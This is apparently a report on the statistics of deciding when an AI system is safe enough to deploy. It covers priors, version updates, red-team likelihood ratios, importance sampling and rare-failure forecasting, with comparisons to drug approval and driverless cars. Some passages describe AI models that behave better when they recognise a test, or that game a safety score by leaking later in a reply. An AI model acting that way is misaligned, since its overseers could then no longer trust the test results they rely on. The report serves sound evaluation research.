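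Luettgau and colleagues recommend stating the prior openly, basing it on experience such as results from the same model family, and keeping it weak enough for new data to overturn. They also recommend checking what results the prior implies before using it. This would help a regulator because a vendor's assumptions would be written down where others could dispute them.

Regulators should not adopt one proposed rule for deciding that two models perform equally well. The rule compares the ranges that contain each model's true rate with 95% probability, and it treats the models as equivalent if the narrower range lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose an old model caused 200 harms in 10,000 tests, which gives a range of about 1.7% to 2.3%. A new model with one harm in 20 tests has a range of roughly 0.3% to 21%, if the evaluator starts from a flat prior. Under the rule, the two models count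 as equivalent, although the new one could be several times more dangerous. Less testing widens the range, which makes it easier for a model to pass as equivalent. A safer rule would set a tolerable difference beforehand and require the data to rule out anything larger.

Later work supports using hierarchical models for small samples. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares four methods. Those that ignored how the data were grouped gave biased estimates and could show false differences between models. On tests of AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of its closest competitor. However, stable estimates can still be inaccurate. Medicare's estimates for small hospitals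 were also very stable, because they hardly depended on what happened at those hospitals.

Hierarchical models can also account for test prompts that repeat one another. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts by a numerical measure of their meaning and estimate how strongly results within each group are correlated. This reduced the average error by 4% to 73% on tests of resistance to attacks. A vendor could use the estimated correlation to calculate an effective sample size, provided that the data include some failures.

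Few evaluators use these models, though Future Ethics reports that the US standards agency NIST has called a closely related family of methods promising. Statisticians disagree about whether to use priors at all. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method that lets evaluators reuse earlier evidence "when justified". *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a toolkit for small AI evaluations, chooses methods without priors but concedes that one of its own recommendations counts in favour of Bayesian ones. The harder question for a safety designation is what would justify reusing earlier evidence.

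### When a new version replaces the old one

The system most similar to a new release is an earlier version of the same product. Suppose the law firm's employees have used release 3.1 of the assistant for 30 days, or 300,000 conversations, with no leak. The vendor then offers release 3.2, which can also send emails.

Simple shrinkage would work badly for a new release that can send email when the earlier systems could not. If the vendor ran 50 tests of the new release and used a prior worth 100 tests, two thirds of the estimate would come from the earlier systems. Even if the new release leaked in five of its 50 tests, the prior would pull its estimated leak rate from 10% to below 5%.

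On the strictest view, release 3.2 starts with no record. Daniels and Tudor write that a claim about reliability holds only for the version tested, on the same hardware, and that after any change the earlier data no longer count unless somebody can justify keeping them. They give the example of software that had worked on the Ariane 4 rocket but failed on Ariane 5's first flight in 1996, because the new rocket followed a different path. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, likewise accepts experience from past use only for an identical system under identical conditions.

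If the count restarts with each update, the law firm needs only one day to collect the 10,000 clean conversations it needs. Meeting a limit of 1 in a million would take about 300 days, so a vendor that updates its product every month would never finish. The vendor might also put off fixing a known fault to avoid losing its record, which would make the product less safe.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, suggest that the standard is too harsh. They argue that a small change can make a system much less reliable but rarely does, so the old version's record is still relevant. They extend conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst about everything the assessor has not stated. In their version, the assessor also states how confident they are that the new system is no worse than the old one.

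The table applies their formulas to the law firm. The assessor is 90% confident that each release meets a design goal of 3 leaks in a million conversations, and wants 95% confidence that release 3.2 is within the limit of 3 in 10,000. An assessor who ignored release 3.1 would need about 2,500 clean conversations with release 3.2.

| Clean conversations with release 3.1 | Needed with 3.2 if the assessor is 95% confident it is no worse | Needed if the assessor is 80% confident |
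|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,700 | 2,900 |
| 2,500 | 1,700 | 2,900 |
| 15,000 | 560 | 3,100 |
| 300,000 | 3,400 | 5,900 |

If the assessor is 95% confident in the update, an old record of 15,000 conversations reduces the new testing needed by more than three quarters. The old record never helps at 80% confidence, because the assessor then has more doubt about the update than about the new release on its own.

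The last row looks absurd because a longer clean record for the old release increases the testing required for the new one. Salako and colleagues found the same effect for a self-driving car that moves to a second city. The longer record makes it more likely that the old release is almost perfect. But the method assumes that if the old release is almost perfect, the new one is just over the limit, because the assessor has stated nothing that rules this out. Salako and colleagues expect most people to reject such a belief. They suggest that an absurd result may mean the assessor has left out something the evidence supports, or has made a mistake in describing it. They also call it unethical and dangerous to choose whichever description gives the most favourable answer.

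The method therefore needs evidence that can justify 95% confidence that an update is no worse. Salako and colleagues' clearest case is an independent monitor that can only make a system safer. Apart from rare mistakes in adding the monitor, the new system would fail only where the old one would also have failed. A filter that removes confidential files before the assistant sees them is one such change. Adding the ability to send emails has the opposite effect, because release 3.2 keeps every way of leaking that release 3.1 had and gains another. For fixes to known faults, the vendor can look at how often past fixes made things worse. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a process with an unbroken record, the vendor would need 18 updates in a row with no deterioration to justify 95% confidence.

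The firm can still use part of the old record if it divides the new release's work in two. Suppose the underlying model is unchanged and one conversation in ten involves sending an email. The firm can then use the 300,000 earlier conversations as evidence that leaks are very rare in the other nine. To keep the overall rate within 3 in 10,000, it has to show that fewer than about 29 in 10,000 of the email conversations leak. If it splits the permitted error equally between the two bounds, that takes about 1,275 email conversations without a leak, instead of 10,000 conversations of all kinds. If the vendor has also retrained the model, the firm needs new evidence about the other conversations too.

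A vendor could instead cite its development process, arguing that its other products have turned out well. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, model this argument for software simple enough that it might contain no faults at all. In a simplified example, the assessor starts with a 5% doubt that the process produces fault-free programs at least 90% of the time. Ten earlier products that each passed 10,000 tests reduce the doubt to 2.1%. Increasing this to a million tests each leaves the doubt at 2.1%, while 50 products that each passed 10,000 tests reduce it to 0.05%. Evidence from many products is therefore more useful for judging a process than long tests of a few, but Zhao and colleagues concede that so many similar products will rarely exist.

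Zhao and colleagues also found that clean records can raise doubt. In a more realistic version of the model, an assessor who states only minimal beliefs has 5% doubt at first and 5.7% after seeing ten products with clean records. The records could come from a process that makes fault-free programs or from one that makes very reliable programs with some faults, and nothing the assessor has stated makes the second less likely. Stating more beliefs usually fixes the problem. They suggest that the company and the regulator negotiate each belief separately, so that they argue about specific numbers instead of whether to trust the company.

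When a developer cites its earlier language models as a track record, it is citing only a handful of products made with different training methods, so they are not repeated results of one process. If none of those models could send emails, their record contains no evidence about how safely the developer adds that ability.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk if three conditions hold. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially add to the risk. And the developer must not know of any difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk. The developer may then skip the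 independent external evaluation that the code otherwise requires for that risk.

Under this rule, an assistant that gained the ability to send emails would fail for leaks, because email is a new way for confidential records to get out, but it could still pass for risks that email does not affect. Considering each risk separately is sensible because it avoids both starting again unnecessarily and wrongly carrying over the earlier version's whole record. The weakness is that a developer who looks less hard for differences will know of fewer. Comparing two models also takes thousands of tests, so a short benchmark could easily miss a doubling of the harm rate from 1% to 2%.

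Small increases can also add up over a series of updates. If each new model became the reference for the next, ten increases of 3% would raise the total by 34%. A regulator can prevent this by comparing every update with the last version that went through a full assessment.

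## Getting more evidence from each test

Even with earlier records, an assessor usually has to run some new tests. A volume gate counts these tests equally, which is a mistake when some are much better than others at distinguishing safe systems from unsafe ones. Five red-team campaigns that all fail to make a model misbehave could be strong evidence of safety or no evidence at all, depending on how likely they were to make an unsafe model misbehave.

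### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

Suppose a procedure finds harm in a proportion *q₁* of trials if the system is unsafe, and *q₀* if the system is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. For *n* independent clean trials:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − *q₁*) / (1 − *q₀*)]ⁿ

An assessor updates their belief by multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, while a ratio of 1/9 turns even odds into odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% chance that the system is unsafe.

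Kaur compares procedures using illustrative rates, not measurements. The table shows how much a clean result reduces the odds that the system is unsafe.

| Procedure | Clean trials | *q₁* | *q₀* | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts | 520 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 |
| Benchmark prompts | 4,400 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 9 |
| Campaign A | 1 | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Campaign B | 5 | 90% | 85% | 7.6 |
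| Campaign C | 5 | 90% | 90% | 1 |

One clean run of campaign A provides about as much evidence as 4,400 benchmark prompts, and more evidence than five clean runs of campaign B. Campaign C provides no evidence because it succeeds equally often against both kinds of system. Developers often report only an attack success rate, but these differences depend on both rates. A procedure can have a high *q₀* if, for example, its grader often mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones.

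According to the formula, five clean runs of campaign A would divide the odds by about 59,000. That figure isn't credible, because all five runs may miss the same flaw. If 5% of unsafe systems have a flaw that no campaign of this type can find, five clean runs divide the odds by only about 12. A different type of campaign would then be more useful than a sixth run.

### Positive controls

To estimate *q₁*, testers need a positive control, a system they know to be unsafe. The law firm's vendor could make one by switching off the assistant's access controls. If testers find few leaks with the access controls off, a clean result with them on is only weak evidence of safety. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build reference models with known dangerous abilities, but almost none publish how often their tests catch these models.

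A positive control also needs enough trials. Suppose campaign A succeeds in nine out of ten runs against the control. With 95% confidence, the true success rate could be as low as 61%. At that rate, one clean run against the real system divides the odds by 2.3 instead of 9.

Estimating *q₀* is harder because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. The vendor can measure part of *q₀* by testing a copy of the assistant that has no confidential files, since any leak the grader reports there is a false alarm. If the testers can only put an upper limit on *q₀*, they can use that limit in the formula, which will then understate the evidence from a clean result.

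The control may also be easier to catch than the system under test. If the system recognises tests and behaves better in them, it has a lower *q₁* than a control that does not, so the formula would overstate the value of the system's clean record.

### When one failure outweighs a clean record

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result could shift the odds within a given budget. For a benchmark, the result that argues most strongly for safety is a clean record. Since the number of affordable trials limits how much a clean record can show, there is a harm rate below which no feasible benchmark is informative enough:

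lowest workable harm rate ≈ ln(*F*) / (*N*(1 − *r*))

*F* is the factor by which the odds that the system is unsafe should fall, *N* is the largest feasible number of trials, and *r* is the acceptable harm rate divided by the unsafe rate. If *N* is 100,000 and *r* is one half, a clean record can halve the odds only if the unsafe rate is at least 1.4 in 100,000. A tenfold reduction requires an unsafe rate of at least 4.6 in 100,000.

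A developer cannot avoid this limit by converting the results into a grade or an index, because that adds no information. A more sensitive grader that also counts borderline answers might help. If unsafe models also give more borderline answers than acceptable models do, including those answers makes the event being counted less rare and the two kinds of model easier to tell apart.

The next table uses the same calculation to show how much a single failure matters when there are 520 prompts and the acceptable failure rate is half the unsafe rate.

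| Unsafe harm rate | Effect of a clean record on the odds | Effect of exactly one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | divided by 13.7 | divided by 6.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | divided by 1.3 | multiplied by 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | divided by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.95 |

For a suite of this length, one harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean record when the unsafe rate is below about 1.3 in 1,000. Kaur also says, correctly, that the clean record is the stronger evidence at 1 in 100, but this is easy to misread. At that rate, even a record with one failure counts in the system's favour, because an unsafe system would have failed about five times.

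One failure can at most double the odds that the system is unsafe here, because an acceptable system is assumed to fail half as often as an unsafe one. A single failure is much stronger evidence when the question is whether a model can do something dangerous at all. If testers reproduce the dangerous output, and their procedure would wrongly report such a success only 1% of the time, the odds that the model has the ability rise by a factor of 100.

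### Testing where failures concentrate

Importance sampling means running more tests where failures are likely, then correcting the result for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of the law firm's conversations concern sealed cases, and the assistant leaks in 2% of those and never elsewhere. Its overall leak rate is 2 in 10,000, so the vendor would find about two leaks in 10,000 ordinary tests, too few for a precise estimate.

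If the vendor uses 5,000 of the 10,000 tests on sealed cases, it will find about 100 leaks. Sealed cases make up 50% of the tests but 1% of real use, so each leak gets a weight of 0.02 and the 100 leaks count as two. The estimate is still 2 in 10,000, but its typical error falls from about 70% to 10%.

This works because the vendor knew where to look. The other 5,000 tests have to cover the remaining 99% of conversations. If all 5,000 are clean, the upper bound on leaks from those conversations is about 6 in 10,000, twice the firm's limit. Ten thousand clean ordinary tests would just have met the limit. Targeted testing therefore gives a better estimate of a known weakness but a looser bound on unknown ones.

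DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends running some tests under ordinary conditions, in case the testers are wrong about where failures lie. DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, applied the method to simulations of a car's cruise control and a drone. The method gave tighter bounds than ordinary random testing, assuming the simulator and the expected operating conditions were realistic.

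*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to measure how often three small language models fail at school mathematics. The researchers took nine word problems and made about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Failures clustered strongly. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

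The method finds such clusters automatically. It starts by sampling all versions equally, shifts towards the values that appear in failures, and repeats this ten times. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling for an equally precise estimate. That case was unusual, since about three quarters of the gains in the same set of results were less than fivefold, and a few cases showed no gain. Gains were largest when the model answered each question many times and the majority answer counted, because majority voting removes scattered errors and leaves the systematic ones. A designation for a chatbot that answers once would therefore benefit less.

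A more serious limitation for safety testing is that the method needs failures to learn from. Nine of the 27 combinations of model and problem produced no failures in the full set of about 100,000 versions, so Kim and colleagues left them out of the comparison. For these, they could report only the ordinary bound for a clean record.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a model's answers instead of the questions it is asked. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled answers from the altered version, and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. On several small models, this method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five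 hundred samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and outside auditors often lack that access. It also requires a grader that recognises harm. If the altered version rarely produces a type of harm that the original produces, most estimates will be too low. The published comparison could not reveal this error for the rarest harms, because Angell and colleagues excluded requests that had produced no harm in 10,000 ordinary samples.

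A precise estimate for one request may also be a poor guide to the risk from another. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. A developer should therefore spread the samples it saves over more wordings.

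### Extrapolating from near misses

Importance sampling requires observing failures, and deliberately causing severe ones can be dangerous even in a test. Developers can instead measure how close the system comes to failing. A language model that refused a request usually had some small chance of complying, and a developer can often calculate the chance of a particular answer from the model's output probabilities without waiting for it to occur.

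Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these chances to predict how risky the worst prompt would be in a much larger set. They convert each prompt's chance of harm, *p*, into a score:

score = −log(−log *p*)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums, suggests that the highest scores often follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it.

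Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The tenth-riskiest has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. Going from the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1% halves the exponent from 8 to 4. If this trend continues, the exponent halves again with each further factor of ten, so the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a 1 in 100 chance and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a 1 in 10 chance. The developer might see no harmful answers during the test and still have good reason to withhold a designation.

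The forecast is sensitive to small differences in the data. If the tenth-riskiest prompt had a chance of 1 in 10⁶ instead, a line through the two points would put the riskiest of 100,000 prompts at 1.7% rather than 10%.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 34% of forecasts were too low. Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, so they missed every other way of giving the same information. Angell and colleagues' sampling method can estimate the chance of any harmful answer, but it requires more computation.

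Real prompts may be harder to forecast. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on prompts from real users that were labelled toxic in a public collection. They measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. In one of the poorer results, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, was roughly 60 times too low.

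The test prompts were a random sample from the same collection, so the test conditions were not the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast can be too low because the line curves upwards beyond the test data, or because the larger set contains a rare kind of prompt that the smaller one missed. Jones and colleagues generated all their prompts about a given dangerous substance from a single instruction, so their prompts were probably more alike than those of real users. A high forecast is therefore a better reason to refuse a designation than a low forecast is to grant one.

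If common prompts don't help predict how a model responds to rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't improve the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum instead retrain the model so that its worst failures are easier to predict. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and the forecasters used 44 prompts to predict the worst of 891. Retraining reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold and made leaks far less likely. A gentler form of retraining reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

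Training for predictability alone can make a model more dangerous. In an early version without safeguards, the forecast error fell by almost 90%, partly because the model became more likely to leak the password. Its highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. A model could also learn to score well without being safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply, in text the score does not cover. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of several models and found no leaks after retraining, compared with 388 before. A regulator who used such a score in an evidence gate would need a similar check that the developer had not trained against. The largest model they retrained had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on the most capable systems.

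### Proving part of the problem away

Testers can also skip inputs they have proved harmless. By the rule in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, a proof that covers all but a share *w* of the inputs in use multiplies the number of clean runs needed by *w*. For a limit of one in a billion, a *w* of one in a million reduces the 3 billion runs to 3,000. If *w* is no larger than the limit, no tests are necessary, because the program would meet the limit even if it failed on every remaining input.

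The law firm could apply this rule to a filter for confidential files. Suppose engineers prove that the filter makes a leak impossible in 95% of conversations, and the other 5% involve scanned documents that it cannot classify. To keep the overall leak rate within 3 in 10,000, the firm has to show that fewer than 60 in 10,000 of the conversations with scanned documents leak. That takes about 500 test conversations of this kind without a leak, instead of 10,000 drawn from all conversations.

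Ray and Thakkar built a tool for the paper, DiSE, which chooses at each step between another proof attempt and more sampling, depending on which would reduce the uncertainty more for the effort involved. In their example, a safety monitor handles inputs below 50 in a simple way. These inputs make up 99.43% of use, and one proof covers them all. The tool then samples only from the other 0.57%, where each run is 176 times as informative as a run on an ordinary input.

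The gains were less impressive on a broader set of programs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* reports full results for 126 of the 601 programs in a public collection. Many of the others used features that the tool does not support, crashed during analysis or took too long. DiSE determined the exact rate for 59 of the 126, which sampling cannot do. But sampling alone gave the tighter result on 62 programs, almost as often as DiSE, and its typical margin of error was smaller. Proof is most useful when failures are rare and confined to a part of the program that engineers can isolate.

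The method also assumes that testers know how often each input occurs in use. If they think the unproven inputs make up 1 in 1,000 but the true share is 1 in 100, the real failure rate could be ten times the bound they report. The collection did not include usage data, so Ray and Thakkar assumed that small numbers were more common than large ones. A vendor could measure the shares in its own traffic, but an attacker could change them. Someone who learns that the law firm's filter can't read scanned documents could send only scanned documents, and the 500 clean conversations would then support no bound lower than 60 leaks in 10,000.

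## How high to set the bar

Better tests give an assessor more evidence for the same effort, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough. A higher bar lets fewer unsafe systems through but keeps more useful ones from people who need them, so the right level depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Weighing the two mistakes

The standard argument for a threshold has four premises:

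1. The system is either unsafe or acceptable, and the assessor can put a probability on each.
2. Approving an unsafe system causes a loss, and so does needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Correct decisions cause no loss.
3. Someone can express both losses in the same unit.
4. The assessor should choose the option with the lower expected loss.

Let *P* be the probability, after testing, that the system is unsafe. The expected loss from approving is *P* times the cost of approving an unsafe system. The expected loss from waiting is (1 − *P*) times the cost of a needless delay. The loss ratio, *L*, is the first cost divided by the second, so approving is the better choice when:

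*P* / (1 − *P*) ≤ 1/*L*

The left side is the odds that the system is unsafe. Those odds equal the prior odds, *O*, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the test result. Kaur therefore arrives at this rule for a clean record:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (*L* × *O*)

If approving an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as a delay, and the assessor starts from even odds that the system is unsafe, a clean record has to lower those odds to 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1%.

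*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) expresses the same rule as a probability threshold, approving a system if its chance of failure is at most the loss from a false rejection divided by the sum of the losses from false rejection and false approval. Any required probability therefore implies a ratio between the two losses. Approving whenever a system is at least 95% likely to be acceptable treats a false approval as 19 times as bad as a false rejection. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) also uses a required probability, but counts only false approvals and leaves the loss from delay to later work.

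An ordinary clean-record test at 95% confidence can imply a much lower ratio between the harm of an unsafe approval and that of a needless delay. Suppose an unsafe system causes harm in 1 of 100 trials and an acceptable one does so half as often. The usual 299 clean trials then divide the odds that the system is unsafe by only 4.5. If those odds started even, approval is justified only if an unsafe approval is at most 4.5 times as bad as a needless delay.

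The table shows how many clean trials the rule requires starting from even odds, again assuming that an acceptable system has half the harm rate of an unsafe one.

| Unsafe harm rate | *L* = 10 | *L* = 100 | *L* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 915 | 1,829 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 18,407 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 184,193 |

The number of trials is roughly 2 ln(*L* × *O*)/*p*, where *p* is the unsafe harm rate. A loss ratio 100 times larger only doubles the testing, while a harm rate 100 times smaller multiplies it by 100. People who disagree about the bar should therefore argue first about which harm rate to rule out.

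These figures are minimums. A system with a harm rate of 1 in 200 is acceptable in the first row, but it has only a 1% chance of completing 915 trials without a failure. Under a sensible gate, the system could make up for failures with more clean trials. Each failure doubles the odds that it is unsafe, and about 138 clean trials offset that. At a loss ratio of 100, such a system would then need about 3,000 trials on average to qualify.

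### More use, stricter limits

If one query in a million causes harm, a service that answers a billion queries a day would cause a thousand harms a day. To keep the total to one a day, its harm rate has to be one in a billion. With a loss ratio of 100 and even odds, supporting that rate takes about 9.2 billion clean trials, or roughly nine days of the service's traffic. A service with 10,000 queries a day also needs about nine days of its own traffic to support a limit of one harm a day. For a limit of one harm a year, either service would need about nine years of its own traffic.

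The benefits usually grow with use too, so wider use doesn't always require a lower failure rate. If a thousand people a day receive a slightly wrong recipe and a billion receive a good answer, each user faces the same balance of risk and benefit as when the service was small. The permitted rate has to fall as use grows if the total number of failures must be limited, either because the victims are outsiders who gain nothing from the extra use or because a single failure would be a disaster.

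### When another test is worth its price

Testing takes money and time, so an assessor also has to decide when to stop. Suppose the law firm would lose $10 million by approving an unsafe assistant and $100,000 by needlessly delaying an acceptable one. It thinks there is a 10% chance the assistant is unsafe. Without any test, the firm should wait, because waiting has an expected loss of $90,000 and approving has an expected loss of $1 million.

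Now suppose the firm can commission a red-team exercise that an unsafe assistant would pass 1% of the time and an acceptable one 90% of the time. If the firm approves only after a pass, its expected loss falls to $19,000. Of this, $10,000 comes from the chance that an unsafe assistant passes and $9,000 from the chance that an acceptable one fails. The exercise is worth commissioning if its price plus the cost of any delay is less than $71,000.

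Once the assistant passes the first test, the chance that it is unsafe is about 0.12%, and the expected loss from approving it is about $12,000. Even a perfect second test could not save more than that on average.

A test has no value for a decision it cannot change. The firm will wait unless a result divides the odds that the system is unsafe by at least 11. If an unsafe system has a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a clean run of 520 benchmark prompts divides those odds by only 1.3. With that evidence alone, the firm would wait whatever the result.

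### Disputed losses and disputed priors

Few people could agree on the monetary cost of a leaked medical file, let alone a death. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) suggests giving a plausible range for the product of the prior odds and the cost ratio, then checking whether the best threshold changes within it. A range is often good enough for a safety test, because the number of trials depends on that product only through its logarithm.

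The same applies to priors. At an unsafe harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and a loss ratio of 100, an assessor who thinks the system has a 10% chance of being unsafe needs 4,813 clean trials, while one who thinks the chance is 90% needs 13,595. A regulator could settle the disagreement by requiring the larger number. A developer who puts the chance at 0.5% needs no tests, because *L* × *O* is then below 1. A developer that sets its own prior can therefore exempt itself from testing, which is a good reason to make it publish both *L* and *O*, as Kaur recommends.

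Adding up losses raises a different problem, because the people who bear the risk may not be those who gain. The law firm's employees save time, but its clients suffer if a record leaks. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) models approval as asking each stakeholder whether the deployment is acceptable, perhaps compared with the system already in use. Requiring unanimous approval protects a minority whose losses would be outweighed in a sum, but it also lets one stakeholder block a deployment that would greatly help everyone else.

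The people who decide how much evidence is enough have their own interests. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market organisation, argues that drug regulators are too cautious because newspapers can name the victims of a bad approval, while those who die waiting are in "an invisible graveyard". An AI company that issues its own designation has an incentive to be less cautious, because it loses revenue each month it delays and other people may bear much of the harm from a mistaken designation.

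### The cost of waiting for nearly perfect cars

The best-known case for a lower bar comes from self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a study in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 possible futures for American roads, where more than 37,000 people died in 2016. In one future, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in every future Kalra and Groves examined, and in the short run in most of them.

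The result depends partly on the assumption that cars improve faster when more people use them. Kalra and Groves thought waiting could do about as well only if cars improved quickly without widespread use, which they considered implausible. Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, and concluded that the right point is "probably somewhere in between". RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the work.

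The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in four cities between 2021 and 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the taxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.

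The comparison somewhat favors the taxis. They did not use freeways in that period and often drove empty, so there was nobody inside to be hurt, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) adds that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Nobody could calculate crash rates for the other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

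Even so, Waymo's cars became much more than 10% safer, at least on this measure, while driving about 0.02% as many miles as humans did in the same places. Kalra and Groves doubted this kind of improvement was possible without widespread use. It weakens the argument that developers must release cars early to improve them, but not the simpler argument that people die on the roads during every year of delay.

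A rule that admits cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers would also be very hard to apply. A developer would need to drive roughly 55 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its cars cause 10% fewer deaths. In September, Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that Waymo claims 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles. Human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance at the 2013 national rate, so even this record is weak evidence about deaths.

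### A different bar for each disease

Drug regulators usually accept a 2.5% chance that a trial will lead them to approve an ineffective drug. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates what chance would minimise the expected harm to patients. The best value was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which makes the usual standard far too strict, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which makes it too lax.

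An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), shows how the calculation works. It scores the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, based on deaths and disability among the people who have it, and uses that score as the harm per patient of rejecting a drug that works. It estimates the harm of approving a drug that doesn't work, which comes from side effects, at 0.07 per patient for every disease. The loss ratio is 0.07 divided by the severity.

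| Disease | Severity | Loss ratio | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.1 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 0.26 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 0.7 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

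The usual 2.5% is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the 2015 version and too lax for the other five.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also find that trials for the deadliest diseases should be smaller, because they count the harm from delaying a drug that works. They set this harm at 0.004% of the loss from never approving the drug for each extra patient in each half of the trial, so a thousand more patients per half adds 4%. The harm from delay also limits how much more evidence is justified when a disease affects more people. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease has about 2,200 times as many patients as one type of viral pneumonia with a similar severity score, but its optimal trial is only 57% larger. Developers can run some AI tests in parallel, which makes delay less of a concern, so wide use of an AI system could justify a much larger increase in testing.

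The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. Montazerhodjat and Lo start from even odds that a drug works and assume the same side effects for every drug, though the side effects of a toxic cancer drug could easily be worse than the 0.07 they use. Their thresholds also apply to drugs that fail to help, not to the permitted rate of a specific harm. But their central point, that the right bar depends on how badly off people are without the product, carries over to other designations. A loss ratio of 0.1 makes sense for a dying patient with no other treatment. It is harder to justify for the law firm, whose employees can search for documents themselves.

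The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun to allow such reasoning. Its draft guidance of January 2026 accepts success criteria based on benefit and risk or on decision theory, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*. A month later, the agency's leaders announced that approval would generally require one pivotal trial instead of two, according to BioPharma Dive. They argued that one well-designed trial can now provide enough evidence, and many recent drugs had already needed only one.

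If each trial has a 2.5% chance of passing an ineffective drug, requiring one trial instead of two raises the chance of approving that drug from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 40. That may be right for pancreatic cancer, but the new default covers most drugs, including those for milder diseases, where Isakov and colleagues would make the standard stricter.

### Where one failure could be catastrophic

Kalra and Groves could compare the lives lost by deploying early with the lives lost by waiting because a faulty car kills a few people at a time and its maker can withdraw it. The case for precaution is strongest when one failure could kill many people and withdrawing the product would not stop the deaths, for example if a model helps someone release a deadly virus.

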